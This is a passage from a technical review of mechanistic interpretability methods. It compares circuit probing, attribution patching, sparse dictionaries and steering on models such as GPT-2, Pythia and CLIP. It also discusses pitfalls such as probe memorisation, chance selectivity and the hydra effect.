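They first trained a one-layer transformer to calculate $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply $a + b$ by $a - b$. The masks recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy, but $a + b$ and $a - b$ with only 1%. Ablating the circuit for either square reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to below 1%. This is good evidence that the network squares both numbers and subtracts, although each circuit kept about 53% of the parameters and so did not locate the computation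 precisely.

Another task, $a^2 + b$, tested whether the method would wrongly find a variable that the network doesn't need. A linear probe decoded the irrelevant $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because the activations identify $b$ and a probe can learn the square of each value. The masked network reached only 54.9%. Chance is 50% here because pairs of numbers such as 2 and 111 have the same square modulo 113, and the test saves an example of only one of them. But ablating the supposed $b^2$ circuit destroyed the network's performance. An ablation is therefore informative only if the mask has first isolated the variable.

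In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues looked for the circuit that matches a verb to its subject despite a distracting noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Ablating a circuit in layer 6's attention step made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", even in sentences with two distracting nouns, a type they had not used to train the mask. Ablating the same number of other neurons, chosen at random, did not have this effect. The same attention step contained a circuit for choosing between "themselves" and "herself" or "himself", made up of mostly different neurons. A linear probe could not have found this step, because it decoded whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly from the early layers onwards.

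The search for subject-verb agreement failed in the larger GPT-2 medium, perhaps because several layers perform the same function and can replace each other. Lepori and colleagues accept that their method can show that a network performs a calculation, but not that it doesn't.

### Later work on masks and intermediate variables

Researchers still use learned masks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies subnetwork probing, a related method from 2021. This method trains the mask to preserve correct answers rather than to group outputs by label.

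*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) raises a serious objection to masks that set parts of the network to zero. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that training the mask may assemble a new solution instead of finding the one the network normally uses. The paper proposes replacing removed parts with their activations on an altered input, as in activation patching.

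*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests an intermediate variable without learning a mask. In the John-and-Mary task, certain heads in GPT-2 are thought to steer later heads away from the repeated name. The test copies the output of these heads from one sentence into another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. It did 64.5% of the time in the unmodified model, compared with 1% for random edges, so the hypothesis explains much but not all of the behaviour. The figure rose to 93% after extra training designed to concentrate the circuit. Lepori and colleagues could not run this kind of test because their masks can delete a variable but can't give it a different value.

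### What each method needs

| | Circuit probing | Concept-Targeted Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2,000 examples per variable for GPT-2 | 10,000 texts per concept |
| Sparse dictionary | None | A cross-layer transcoder for the whole network |
| Hypothesis | A variable that the network may calculate | A concept that may be present in the activations |
| Work to repeat | One mask for each variable and each part searched | One probe per concept and layer, then one graph per prompt |
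| Result | Neurons in one attention step or MLP | Features and links across layers |

Lepori and colleagues trained each mask for 90 passes through its examples, or 180,000 example presentations. At that rate, searching all 24 attention steps and MLPs in GPT-2 small takes about 4.3 million presentations for one variable. Palit and colleagues report that their Gemma experiments, which included roughly 10,400 graphs, took about 37 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the training of the transcoder, which they downloaded. They say such training takes a lot of compute, so a mask probably takes less for a single question about a network that has no transcoder. Once a transcoder exists, attribution can reuse it for any number of concepts.

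### Why the probe fires and why the network acts

Tracing backwards from a probe explains a score that researchers have added to the network. The network itself may not use the direction the probe reads, so the features that make a toxicity probe fire may have no influence on the model's output.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced probe scores back to features to choose which ones to steer. Steering these features changed the probe scores much more than steering features chosen by correlation, but it was slightly less selective and also affected the scores of unrelated concepts. One would expect this, because the method ranks features by their effect on a probe and doesn't penalize side effects.

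One way around the problem is to start from a score that the network already uses. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced CLIP's own scores for abstract words, such as "angry", on 1,000 icons that did not contain the written word. The circuits typically began with colours and shapes, and objects such as fire became more prominent in later layers. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced influence made the correct word about seven times less probable, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. Icons consisting mainly of the written word produced a different circuit, which led from shapes to text.

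The problem also disappears when the probe itself makes the decision. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traced a linear classifier that predicts people's professions from a language model's activations on their biographies. The training data let the classifier use gender as a shortcut. The SHIFT procedure ablates the features in the circuit that are irrelevant to the task, here those for gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the procedure on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and improved the biased classifier's accuracy on both. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also reduced the reliance on gender, mostly through the ablation. A bird classifier fitted to a frozen vision transformer's activations would be similar, because any "water" feature that raises its score for "waterbird" also affects the label it assigns.

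## How the methods compare in cost and accuracy

A method that needs little computation to trace each circuit may still need a lot of setup, such as training a dictionary or labeling thousands of examples. The table lists this one-time setup separately from the work that recurs. In the table, $n$ is the number of input pairs and $k$ is the number of parts or edges to test.

| Method | Once per network | Once per task or concept | For each circuit | Human time |
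|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive patching | Nothing | $n$ matched pairs of inputs | $2n + nk$ forward passes | Design the altered inputs, interpret the parts |
| Attribution patching | Nothing | $n$ matched pairs of inputs | $2n$ forward and $n$ backward passes (several times more with integrated gradients) | Design the altered inputs, interpret the parts |
| Localizer | Nothing | Two matched sets of stimuli, such as 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words | One forward pass per stimulus | Design a contrast that isolates the concept |
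| Dictionary-based tracing (ViSAE) | A dictionary for every layer and a name for every feature | Nothing | One forward pass, plus one block for each active concept | Check the names |
| Probe-targeted tracing | A cross-layer transcoder | 10,000 labelled texts, with a forward pass for each | One forward pass, plus backward passes from the probe and the selected features | Check what the probe detects, interpret the features |

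Patching and attribution give a circuit for a whole task, while ViSAE and probe-targeted tracing give one for a single photograph or prompt. A localizer gives a list of units without the edges between them.

Human time is the hardest part to estimate. Labelling 10,000 texts at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, but researchers can often use texts that are already labelled. Interpreting a circuit of attention heads may take much longer than checking a circuit of named concepts, but there seem to be no published measurements of how long either takes.

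### When a dictionary pays for itself

A dictionary saves computation overall only if researchers trace enough circuits with it. The break-even number is

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{dictionary}}}$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of the dictionary, and the two values of $c$ are the costs of one circuit without and with it.

The following example uses ViT-B/16, with one circuit per class and 128 photographs per class. It gives compute as a rough count of single-image forward passes, not as measured time.

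- **Search without a dictionary: 261,000.** This is the cost of testing 2,041 edges on every photograph, as in Żukowska and colleagues' method.
- **Tracing with a dictionary: 3,900.** The 220 ablations per photograph in the earlier example, with 20 active concepts per layer, cost about as much as 30 forward passes once the encoders are included.
- **Training the dictionary: 6.3 million.** Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens (patches and CLS tokens), or about 1.27 million images at 197 tokens each. Each image takes one forward pass, and training twelve autoencoders with 6,144 features each adds the equivalent of about four more.

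The break-even point is 6,300,000 / (261,000 − 3,900), or about 25 classes. It would be about 39 classes if 500 concepts were active in each layer instead of 20. A cross-layer transcoder has nearly four times as many weights as the twelve autoencoders, so using one would raise the fixed compute to about 20 million passes and the break-even point to 78 classes, assuming the same compute per circuit.

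Choosing the dictionary's settings can take more compute than the final training run. Chen and colleagues tried five strengths of the sparsity penalty and four dictionary sizes. Training a full-length autoencoder run for each of the 20 combinations would move the break-even point to around 460 classes, almost half of ImageNet's 1,000. They reduced the compute needed by tuning on one network and using the same settings for three others.

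Compared with attribution patching, however, training a dictionary never saves computation in this illustration. Attribution with five steps of integrated gradients takes about 17 passes per photograph, or 2,200 per class, while tracing with a dictionary takes 3,900 per class. The reason to train a dictionary must therefore be the named concepts it provides. If neurons can serve as the nodes, as Arora and colleagues argue for language models, researchers may not need to train one at all.

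No published study appears to have timed all five methods on the same network, task and hardware. The closest comparisons are between two versions of one method, such as ordinary and accelerated path patching. Palit and colleagues' 37 hours for roughly 10,400 graphs is about 13 seconds per graph, excluding the transcoder's training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 736 hours of GPU time for extracting circuits with ACDC, which cuts edges one at a time. That is almost ten hours for each of the 75 circuits in the main experiment, though the total probably includes the search for suitable thresholds. These two figures are a poor basis for comparing the methods, because the first is for circuits from single prompts and the second is for circuits from about a thousand examples.

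### What the extra computation buys

Makou and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ACDC with that of EAP-IG, the gradient method. Their main task was copying, where the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The table shows how often the circuit alone gave the right word.

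| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 36% (1.5 times the edges) |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times) |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

EAP-IG scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-ranked ones, which may not connect into a working path. ACDC measures the output again after each cut, so it is less likely to break the only remaining path.

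The size of the gap may differ on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits that were at least 85% faithful with only a few percent of a model's edges. The gap also depends on the measure used. Makou and colleagues required the correct word to rank first in the whole vocabulary, and a circuit can restore much of the preference for one word over another without meeting that requirement.

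The main published comparison for concept circuits is between kinds of dictionary. Chen and colleagues built circuits from cross-layer transcoders and from autoencoders for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, matching the dictionaries' size and sparsity. They measured faithfulness by setting every concept outside the circuit to its average activation. They then removed the circuit and measured the faithfulness of what was left, which they call completeness. A low completeness score is better because it means the circuit contained most of what the network needed.

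On CLIP, the transcoder circuits were better by an average of 24.4% in faithfulness and 22.1% in completeness. These are probably percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 60% to 71% as 11.0%. The transcoder circuits were also better on DINO and on the network trained with labels, at every circuit size tested.

This is good evidence that the transcoder's concepts capture more of the computation than an autoencoder's, but the comparison did not use equal training computation. Because each transcoder feature can write to several layers, a transcoder has many more weights than an autoencoder with the same number of features and takes more computation to train. A larger autoencoder might have closed some of the gap. Chen and colleagues also do not explain how they treated the part of each activation that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, which could favour either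 method.

### WaterBirds as a test of editing

WaterBirds tests whether researchers can use the concepts they find to correct a network. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2019, pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, about 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A classifier that used only the background would be about 95% accurate on these pictures, but would get every waterbird on land wrong.

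The pictures fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, usually the one for waterbirds on land.

In Li and colleagues' example of a waterbird on land, setting "tree" and "rock" to zero corrected the label and left "bird" at 7.09 and "water" at 3.90. "Water" may also describe the background, so the corrected label could still depend partly on the shortcut. Removing land concepts might also make the model more likely to label landbirds as waterbirds, so a fair test has to include landbirds.

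Chen and colleagues did include some. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer of CLIP-ViT-B/32 and chose the concepts to remove automatically. They traced one circuit for training pictures with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds, on the assumption that concepts in both circuits describe the bird. They set the remaining concepts, those in only one circuit, to their average activations:

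$$\text{removed} = (C_{\text{water}} \cup C_{\text{land}}) \setminus (C_{\text{water}} \cap C_{\text{land}})$$

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active concepts | 100% | 22% |
| Autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Transcoder circuit | 95% | 71% |

BatchTopK is a variant of the autoencoder that controls sparsity across a whole batch of inputs. SpLiCE describes CLIP's final output as a combination of a few words, and researchers then remove land words such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand.

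The transcoder gained 23 points on waterbirds on land and lost only 3 on landbirds on land, so it did not simply push every picture towards "waterbird". With the same rule for choosing concepts, the autoencoder gained only 5 points, so the type of dictionary seems to matter a great deal for this edit.

The table covers only the two groups on land. Chen and colleagues also removed water concepts, which could have affected results for landbirds and waterbirds on water. Without those results, readers can't tell whether waterbirds on land were still the worst group after the edit.

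Their rule for choosing concepts could also misclassify features of the birds as background. Most training pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, so a concept such as "webbed feet" could appear only in the water circuit. Balancing the species in each set of pictures would prevent this, but Chen and colleagues do not mention doing so.

The transcoder circuit may outperform SpLiCE partly because it includes earlier layers, while SpLiCE edits only the final output. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) improved results on WaterBirds by suppressing autoencoder features, and found that middle layers were best for separating the bird from the background. An autoencoder edit might therefore do better or worse than 53%, depending on the layer.

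### Whether the two WaterBirds gains are comparable

Li and colleagues report that ViSAE improves worst-group accuracy by 48.2% and outperforms existing methods by 23.8%. Their abstract doesn't give the accuracy before or after. If accuracy started at 48%, as it did for Chen and colleagues, a gain of 48.2 percentage points would raise it to about 96%, while a relative gain of 48.2% would raise it to 71%, the same as the transcoder.

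The reported gains seem more likely to be in percentage points. The benchmark site Wizwand lists Li and colleagues' final worst-group accuracy as 98.5%. If the gains are in percentage points, the starting accuracy would be 50.3%, close to Chen and colleagues' 48%. The best existing method would be at 74.7%, well above the 60% that SpLiCE reached in the later paper, which would suggest different competing methods or a different test. The listing is weak evidence because it gives no details of the set-up.

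In the slide example, Li and colleagues set named land concepts to zero in a CLIP vision transformer. Chen and colleagues instead set automatically chosen land and water concepts to their averages. The slides and abstract do not specify the classifier, how Li and colleagues chose concepts for the full test, or how the edits affected landbirds.

The second paper also lacks this comparison, since it cites ViSAE but leaves it out of the table. The autoencoder that reached 53% cannot stand in for ViSAE because it used Chen and colleagues' automatic rule instead of ViSAE's named concepts. The figures therefore cannot show which method is better, but running both edits on one classifier and reporting results for all four groups would.

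### Edits that work without a circuit

A successful edit is also limited evidence for the circuit behind it. *No Training Wheels* (2025) corrects classifiers without using a dictionary or identifying a circuit. Within a class, it averages the activations of the majority and minority groups separately, then subtracts the difference between the two averages from the residual stream when the network processes a new picture. This improved worst-group accuracy and maintained performance on the other groups. The method takes one forward pass per example, but someone has to label each example's group.

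A follow-up to the SHIFT experiment, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that an edit may need only a small part of a circuit. The original experiment removed 55 gender-related features from the profession classifier's circuit. The follow-up removed only the 10 found after the model converts words into lists of numbers and before any layer processes them.

| Features removed | Accuracy on unbiased data | Worst-group accuracy |
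|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| 10 from the word embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |

Most of the improvement came from features that respond to individual words, such as "she" or "he". A researcher could have found these with a simple localizer, without tracing links between layers. Removing only the other 45 features also gave an accuracy of 84%, so neither set was essential for most of the gain in overall accuracy.

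### Different circuits for the same task

Another way to judge a fast method is to measure how much of a slower method's circuit it recovers, as Andersen and colleagues did for accelerated path patching. But low overlap counts against the fast method only if the slower method would find the same circuit when run again.

Makou and colleagues tested this with the copying task. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The copying rule is the same however common the words are. They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with new words each time, which gave 15 circuits for each of the five models.

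The middle columns below show the average overlap (IoU) between two circuits. For the last two columns, Makou and colleagues took edges that ACDC selected for only one condition, added them to the core common to all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
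|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

In the largest model, two runs on words from the same band shared less than 40% of their combined edges, yet a circuit from one run worked just as well on another run's test data. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the input determine which of them ACDC keeps.

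In the largest model, circuits for rarer words transferred better, scoring 92% on more common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which probably explains the difference. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure and transferred well, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits mostly transferred better.

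A control experiment checked that the tests could detect separate mechanisms. It used small transformers trained either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The result for word frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to a failure of the tests.

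Overlap with a reference circuit is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. At an IoU of 0.39, as in Pythia-1.4b, two circuits of equal size each contain about 56% of the other's edges. A fast method could miss about 44% of the edges in an ACDC circuit of the same size and still match it about as well as a second ACDC run would. Testing whether the circuit performs the task is more informative, but the score depends on how the test is done.

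One such detail is how a test treats edges outside the circuit. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a more permissive one keeps every edge leaving any part that has at least one selected edge. For the core shared by all conditions in Pythia-1.4b, switching from the strict test to the permissive one raised accuracy from about 12% to 97%. Chen and colleagues' faithfulness test is closer to the permissive one because it ablates concepts but doesn't cut individual edges. Their 24.4% lead is therefore evidence about which concepts to include, but it provides little evidence about the edges between them.

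Measured faithfulness also depends on the values that replace activations outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues normally used activations from an altered input. When they used zero instead, the circuits' performance in the three largest models fell to near chance. Two papers that use different replacement values can therefore report very different faithfulness for the same circuit.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five points. Three runs take three times as much computation as one. In the earlier illustration, this would lower a dictionary's break-even point from 25 classes to about 8, if a single dictionary gave stable circuits. Their nodes were attention heads and MLPs, so they did not test whether circuits of features vary in the same way.

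## Where the probes mislead

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even when the account of what its parts do is wrong. Some causes were discussed earlier: circuits that respond to a keyword instead of a construct, features with the wrong name, and localizers for theory of mind and mathematics whose units mattered no more than random ones. Other errors come from the measurements themselves and can occur even when the stimuli and names are perfect.

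Much of the evidence comes from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which re-examined four reported similarities between language models and brains. The study used 17 models from five families, ranging in size from 0.6 to 72 billion weights.

### Information that is readable but unused

A flexible probe with enough labelled examples may reach high accuracy by memorising the answers, even if the layer it reads doesn't represent the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which every distinct word had a fixed, random tag. "Dog", for example, might always count as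 a preposition. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Trained probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

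Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the difference between its accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on random ones, which is not the same as the selectivity of a unit. The large MLP was almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. With only 10 hidden units, the MLP was much less able to memorise random tags but almost as accurate on real ones.

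The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's lead may come from information about word identity, which makes memorising easier.

Later work found problems with the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model instead of a trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing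 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly the labels can be described using it. A probe that has to memorise many exceptions then gets a poor score even if it is accurate. Researchers also don't have to tune the probe's size.

A probe that passes these checks may still decode a property the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property, but selectivity does not show that the network uses it. Lepori and colleagues' probe, for instance, decoded $b^2$ perfectly from a network that did not need it.

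The most consistent result in the audit has the same limitation. In all 17 models, a linear formula predicted a city's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The formula accounted for 43% to 68% of the variation, compared with almost none when Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels. They point out that this test avoids the errors that affected their other results because it involves no choice of neurons and no intervention. But without an intervention, the test can't show that the models use this location information.

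To test whether models use what the probes found, the researchers tried to make them produce particular concepts. They clamped the MLP neurons most selective for a concept to a fixed value, one neuron at a time. This degraded the output without bringing up the concept. Adding a direction across the whole residual stream worked much better. For Paris, they calculated this direction by subtracting the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about Paris. When they added it while Llama-3.1-8B was writing an everyday story, the view from a character's window changed from a garden to the Eiffel Tower.

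A selective neuron therefore may not be a useful control for its concept. It might still contribute to the concept along with other neurons, since clamping tests only whether it is sufficient on its own. Many of the sentences used to build the direction contain the word "Paris", and the main test measures the probability of words such as "Paris" and "French", so the direction could work partly by promoting those words. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with directions built from sentences that leave out the name.

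### Units that look selective by chance

A localizer examines so many units that some will appear selective even if none of them is. Suppose a network has 100,000 units that output pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher shows it ten stimuli per condition. The difference between a unit's two averages is zero in the long run, but with ten stimuli each it has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The largest of 100,000 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit will show a difference of about

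$$4.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 2.0$$

The best noise unit's averages for the two conditions will be two standard deviations apart. A real difference of that size would sort 84% of new stimuli into the right condition, but this unit would do no better than chance. The problem extends beyond the best unit, since the top 1% of these noise units would have an average difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

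Using more stimuli greatly reduces the differences that noise produces. With 240 per condition, as in the language localizer, the highest-scoring noise unit would show a difference of only 0.4. The theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories per condition, so noise could produce a much larger difference.

Neuroscientists have a famous example of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5,000 of 100,000 units containing only noise would pass such a test by chance.

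The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 100,000, or one in two million. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected units. With either correction, the units that pass will still tend to look more selective than they are, because researchers chose them for their high scores.

Measuring the selected units on new stimuli removes this exaggeration. In one representative model in the audit, the selectivity of individual neurons for concepts fell from about 6 standard deviations on the stimuli used for selection to about 2 on held-out ones. Several concepts fell below the level that meaningless pseudo-concepts reached by chance. A typical held-out score of 2 still suggests that some of the neurons were selective, but reporting only the scores on the original stimuli would have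 overstated their selectivity about threefold.

### Results that depend on the ranking

Held-out stimuli don't help if the ranking excludes some kinds of units from the start. Wu and colleagues found this when they looked for neurons that encode numbers. They gave each of 17 models the sentence "The number is $n$" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded its MLP neurons' activations. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated strongly with the number (0.68 to 0.98 on held-out numbers).

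Number neurons in animal brains tend to have bell-shaped tuning curves, with a peak at a preferred number. Ranking a model's neurons by their correlation with the number can miss neurons of this kind, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits. A neuron with activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the numbers 1 to 5 has a correlation of 1, while one with activations of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0. The ranking puts the second neuron at the bottom, however precisely it responds to 3.

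Wu and colleagues therefore also ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fits, since it can rise and then fall. The table shows how this changed the result and includes a similar comparison for language-specific neurons.

| Claim | How they ranked the neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number neurons have bell-shaped tuning | Correlation with the number | No bell-shaped neurons among the top 30 in any model |
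| | Fit to a quadratic curve | 0% to 43% of the top 30, depending on the model |
| Some neurons serve one language | Attribution | Selective damage to Chinese in 17 of 17 models, to English in 5 of 17 |
| | Difference in activation between languages | Selective damage to Chinese in 7 of 9 models, to English in 7 of 9 |

The quadratic ranking is also biased, because a broad curve poorly fits the activations of a neuron with a narrow peak at 7. It is still enough to refute the claim that the models encode numbers only with steadily rising or falling activations.

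Some of these neurons might also respond to the digits instead of the quantity, much as Wilam's units responded to keywords. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing the neurons' responses to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 between their curves for digits and words, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. These neurons were less consistent in most Qwen models.

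In the language experiment, the researchers ablated the top-ranked neurons for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. When they ranked neurons by attribution, ablating the Chinese neurons reliably caused damage specific to Chinese, but ablating the English neurons rarely caused damage specific to English. The other ranking, which selects neurons that are more active in one language, worked equally well for both.

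Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry reverses. Judging by the number of models, it comes closer to disappearing, and they tried the second ranking on only nine models. In either case, we can't safely conclude that Chinese is localised in these models and English is not. The two rankings select different neurons because an active neuron may have little influence, which is also why a localizer and attribution disagreed about units P and Q earlier.

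Both rankings support the weaker claim that most of the models contain some language-specific neurons. The best remedy is to choose the ranking that fits the question before looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with another ranking.

### Steering with an uneven push

Wu and colleagues first tested steering across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with a simple procedure. They added a concept's direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$ with the same coefficient $\alpha$ in every model:

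$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The effect grew steadily with model size, but this alone does not show that concepts are easier to steer in larger models.

But the same coefficient does not give every model the same push. The lengths of $h$ and $d$ both vary between models. With a coefficient of 1, the added direction was 12% as long as the residual stream in one model and 27% in another. A fair comparison sets the length of the push as a fixed share $c$ of the stream's length:

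$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Dividing $d$ by its length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying that by $c\lVert h \rVert$ gives the push its intended size. If $\lVert h \rVert$ is 200 and $c$ is 0.2, the push has length 40, whatever the original length of $d$.

The 12% and 27% figures are the extremes of a ratio that rises and falls irregularly with model size, so using raw units could not alone have produced a steady trend. The simple procedure also used one fixed layer and measured only the probability of the target word's first token. Changing any one of these three choices made the trend statistically insignificant.

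The layer and strength matter because steering works only within a limited range. The effect rises with $c$, peaks, and then declines as steering starts to damage the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris direction gave fluent text at $c = 0.2$, but at 0.35 the model only repeated "Parisian". When Wu and colleagues used normalised units with $c = 1$ and a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. These results would suggest, equally misleadingly, that steering gets worse with size.

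They therefore chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using some of their 24 concepts, and measured the effect on the others. To pass, a direction had to make its target more likely than a matched control, such as Tokyo for Paris. The control's direction had to make the control more likely than the target, and random directions had to do neither. Pass rates were now between 71% and 100%, and every model did best at a layer about 80% of the way through.

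The effect is the increase in the log-probability of the target words relative to the control words. It was 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, in order of model size. The fitted trend rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

These results show that the original trend was unreliable, but size may still have an effect. In a further test that kept the raw units and fixed layer but used the better measure, the slope was still 0.22, and its confidence interval only just included zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate rise remains possible. They also note that pushes of equal relative length may have different functional effects, since networks can differ in how sensitive they are to them.

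The same caution applies to edits of dictionary features. Li and colleagues raised the activations of the "tree" and "rock" features to 5.00 in one network, which is enough to show that the label can change. Raising a feature to 5.00 in a different network, or with a different dictionary, could be a much larger or smaller change.

### Concepts spread over many units

Ablation can make an important concept look irrelevant if many units carry it. Suppose 1,000 neurons each write 0.01 along the direction for "yellow", for a total of 10. Ablating any one of them leaves 9.99, and the network behaves as before. A researcher who tested all 1,000 one by one would conclude that the network doesn't use "yellow".

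Oskin (2026) found a case like this in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. He trained a language model with 125 million weights in which a quarter of each MLP consists of logical units. Each unit takes two values, A and B, between 0 and 1 and calculates either "A and B" or "A and not B". This design makes some units easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates frequent function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

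Ablating this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next word typically changed by less than a thousandth of its value. Oskin then removed the whole direction that distinguishes function words from content words, whichever units had written it. With $u$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, this is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing this direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random one. The ratio was 228 for a second unit, which tracks sentence boundaries. The model evidently uses these distinctions, but it does not depend on any single unit to make them.

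The ratios probably exaggerate the importance of the directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction may carry very little information. Removing a different direction with equally large variation would be a stricter control. The model's design is also unusual, so the numbers may differ in a standard transformer.

Larger parts of the network showed a similar pattern. Removing the logical units from all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "hydra effect" for cases where other pathways take over from an ablated one.

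A dictionary may divide a concept among several features, such as "red" and "reddish", which makes each feature's edges in the concept circuit look weak. Researchers can group features with similar directions or activations and ablate each group as a whole, but a larger ablation is more likely to also remove unrelated information.

### Testing the methods on a known system

These checks all concern particular results. Researchers can also test the methods themselves on a system they already understand, as Jonas and Kording (2017) did in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early game consoles. They studied its 3,510 transistors as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

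They first disabled one transistor at a time, as in a lesion study, and checked whether each of the three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 are parts of general-purpose circuits, such as those for addition, and have no special connection with any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

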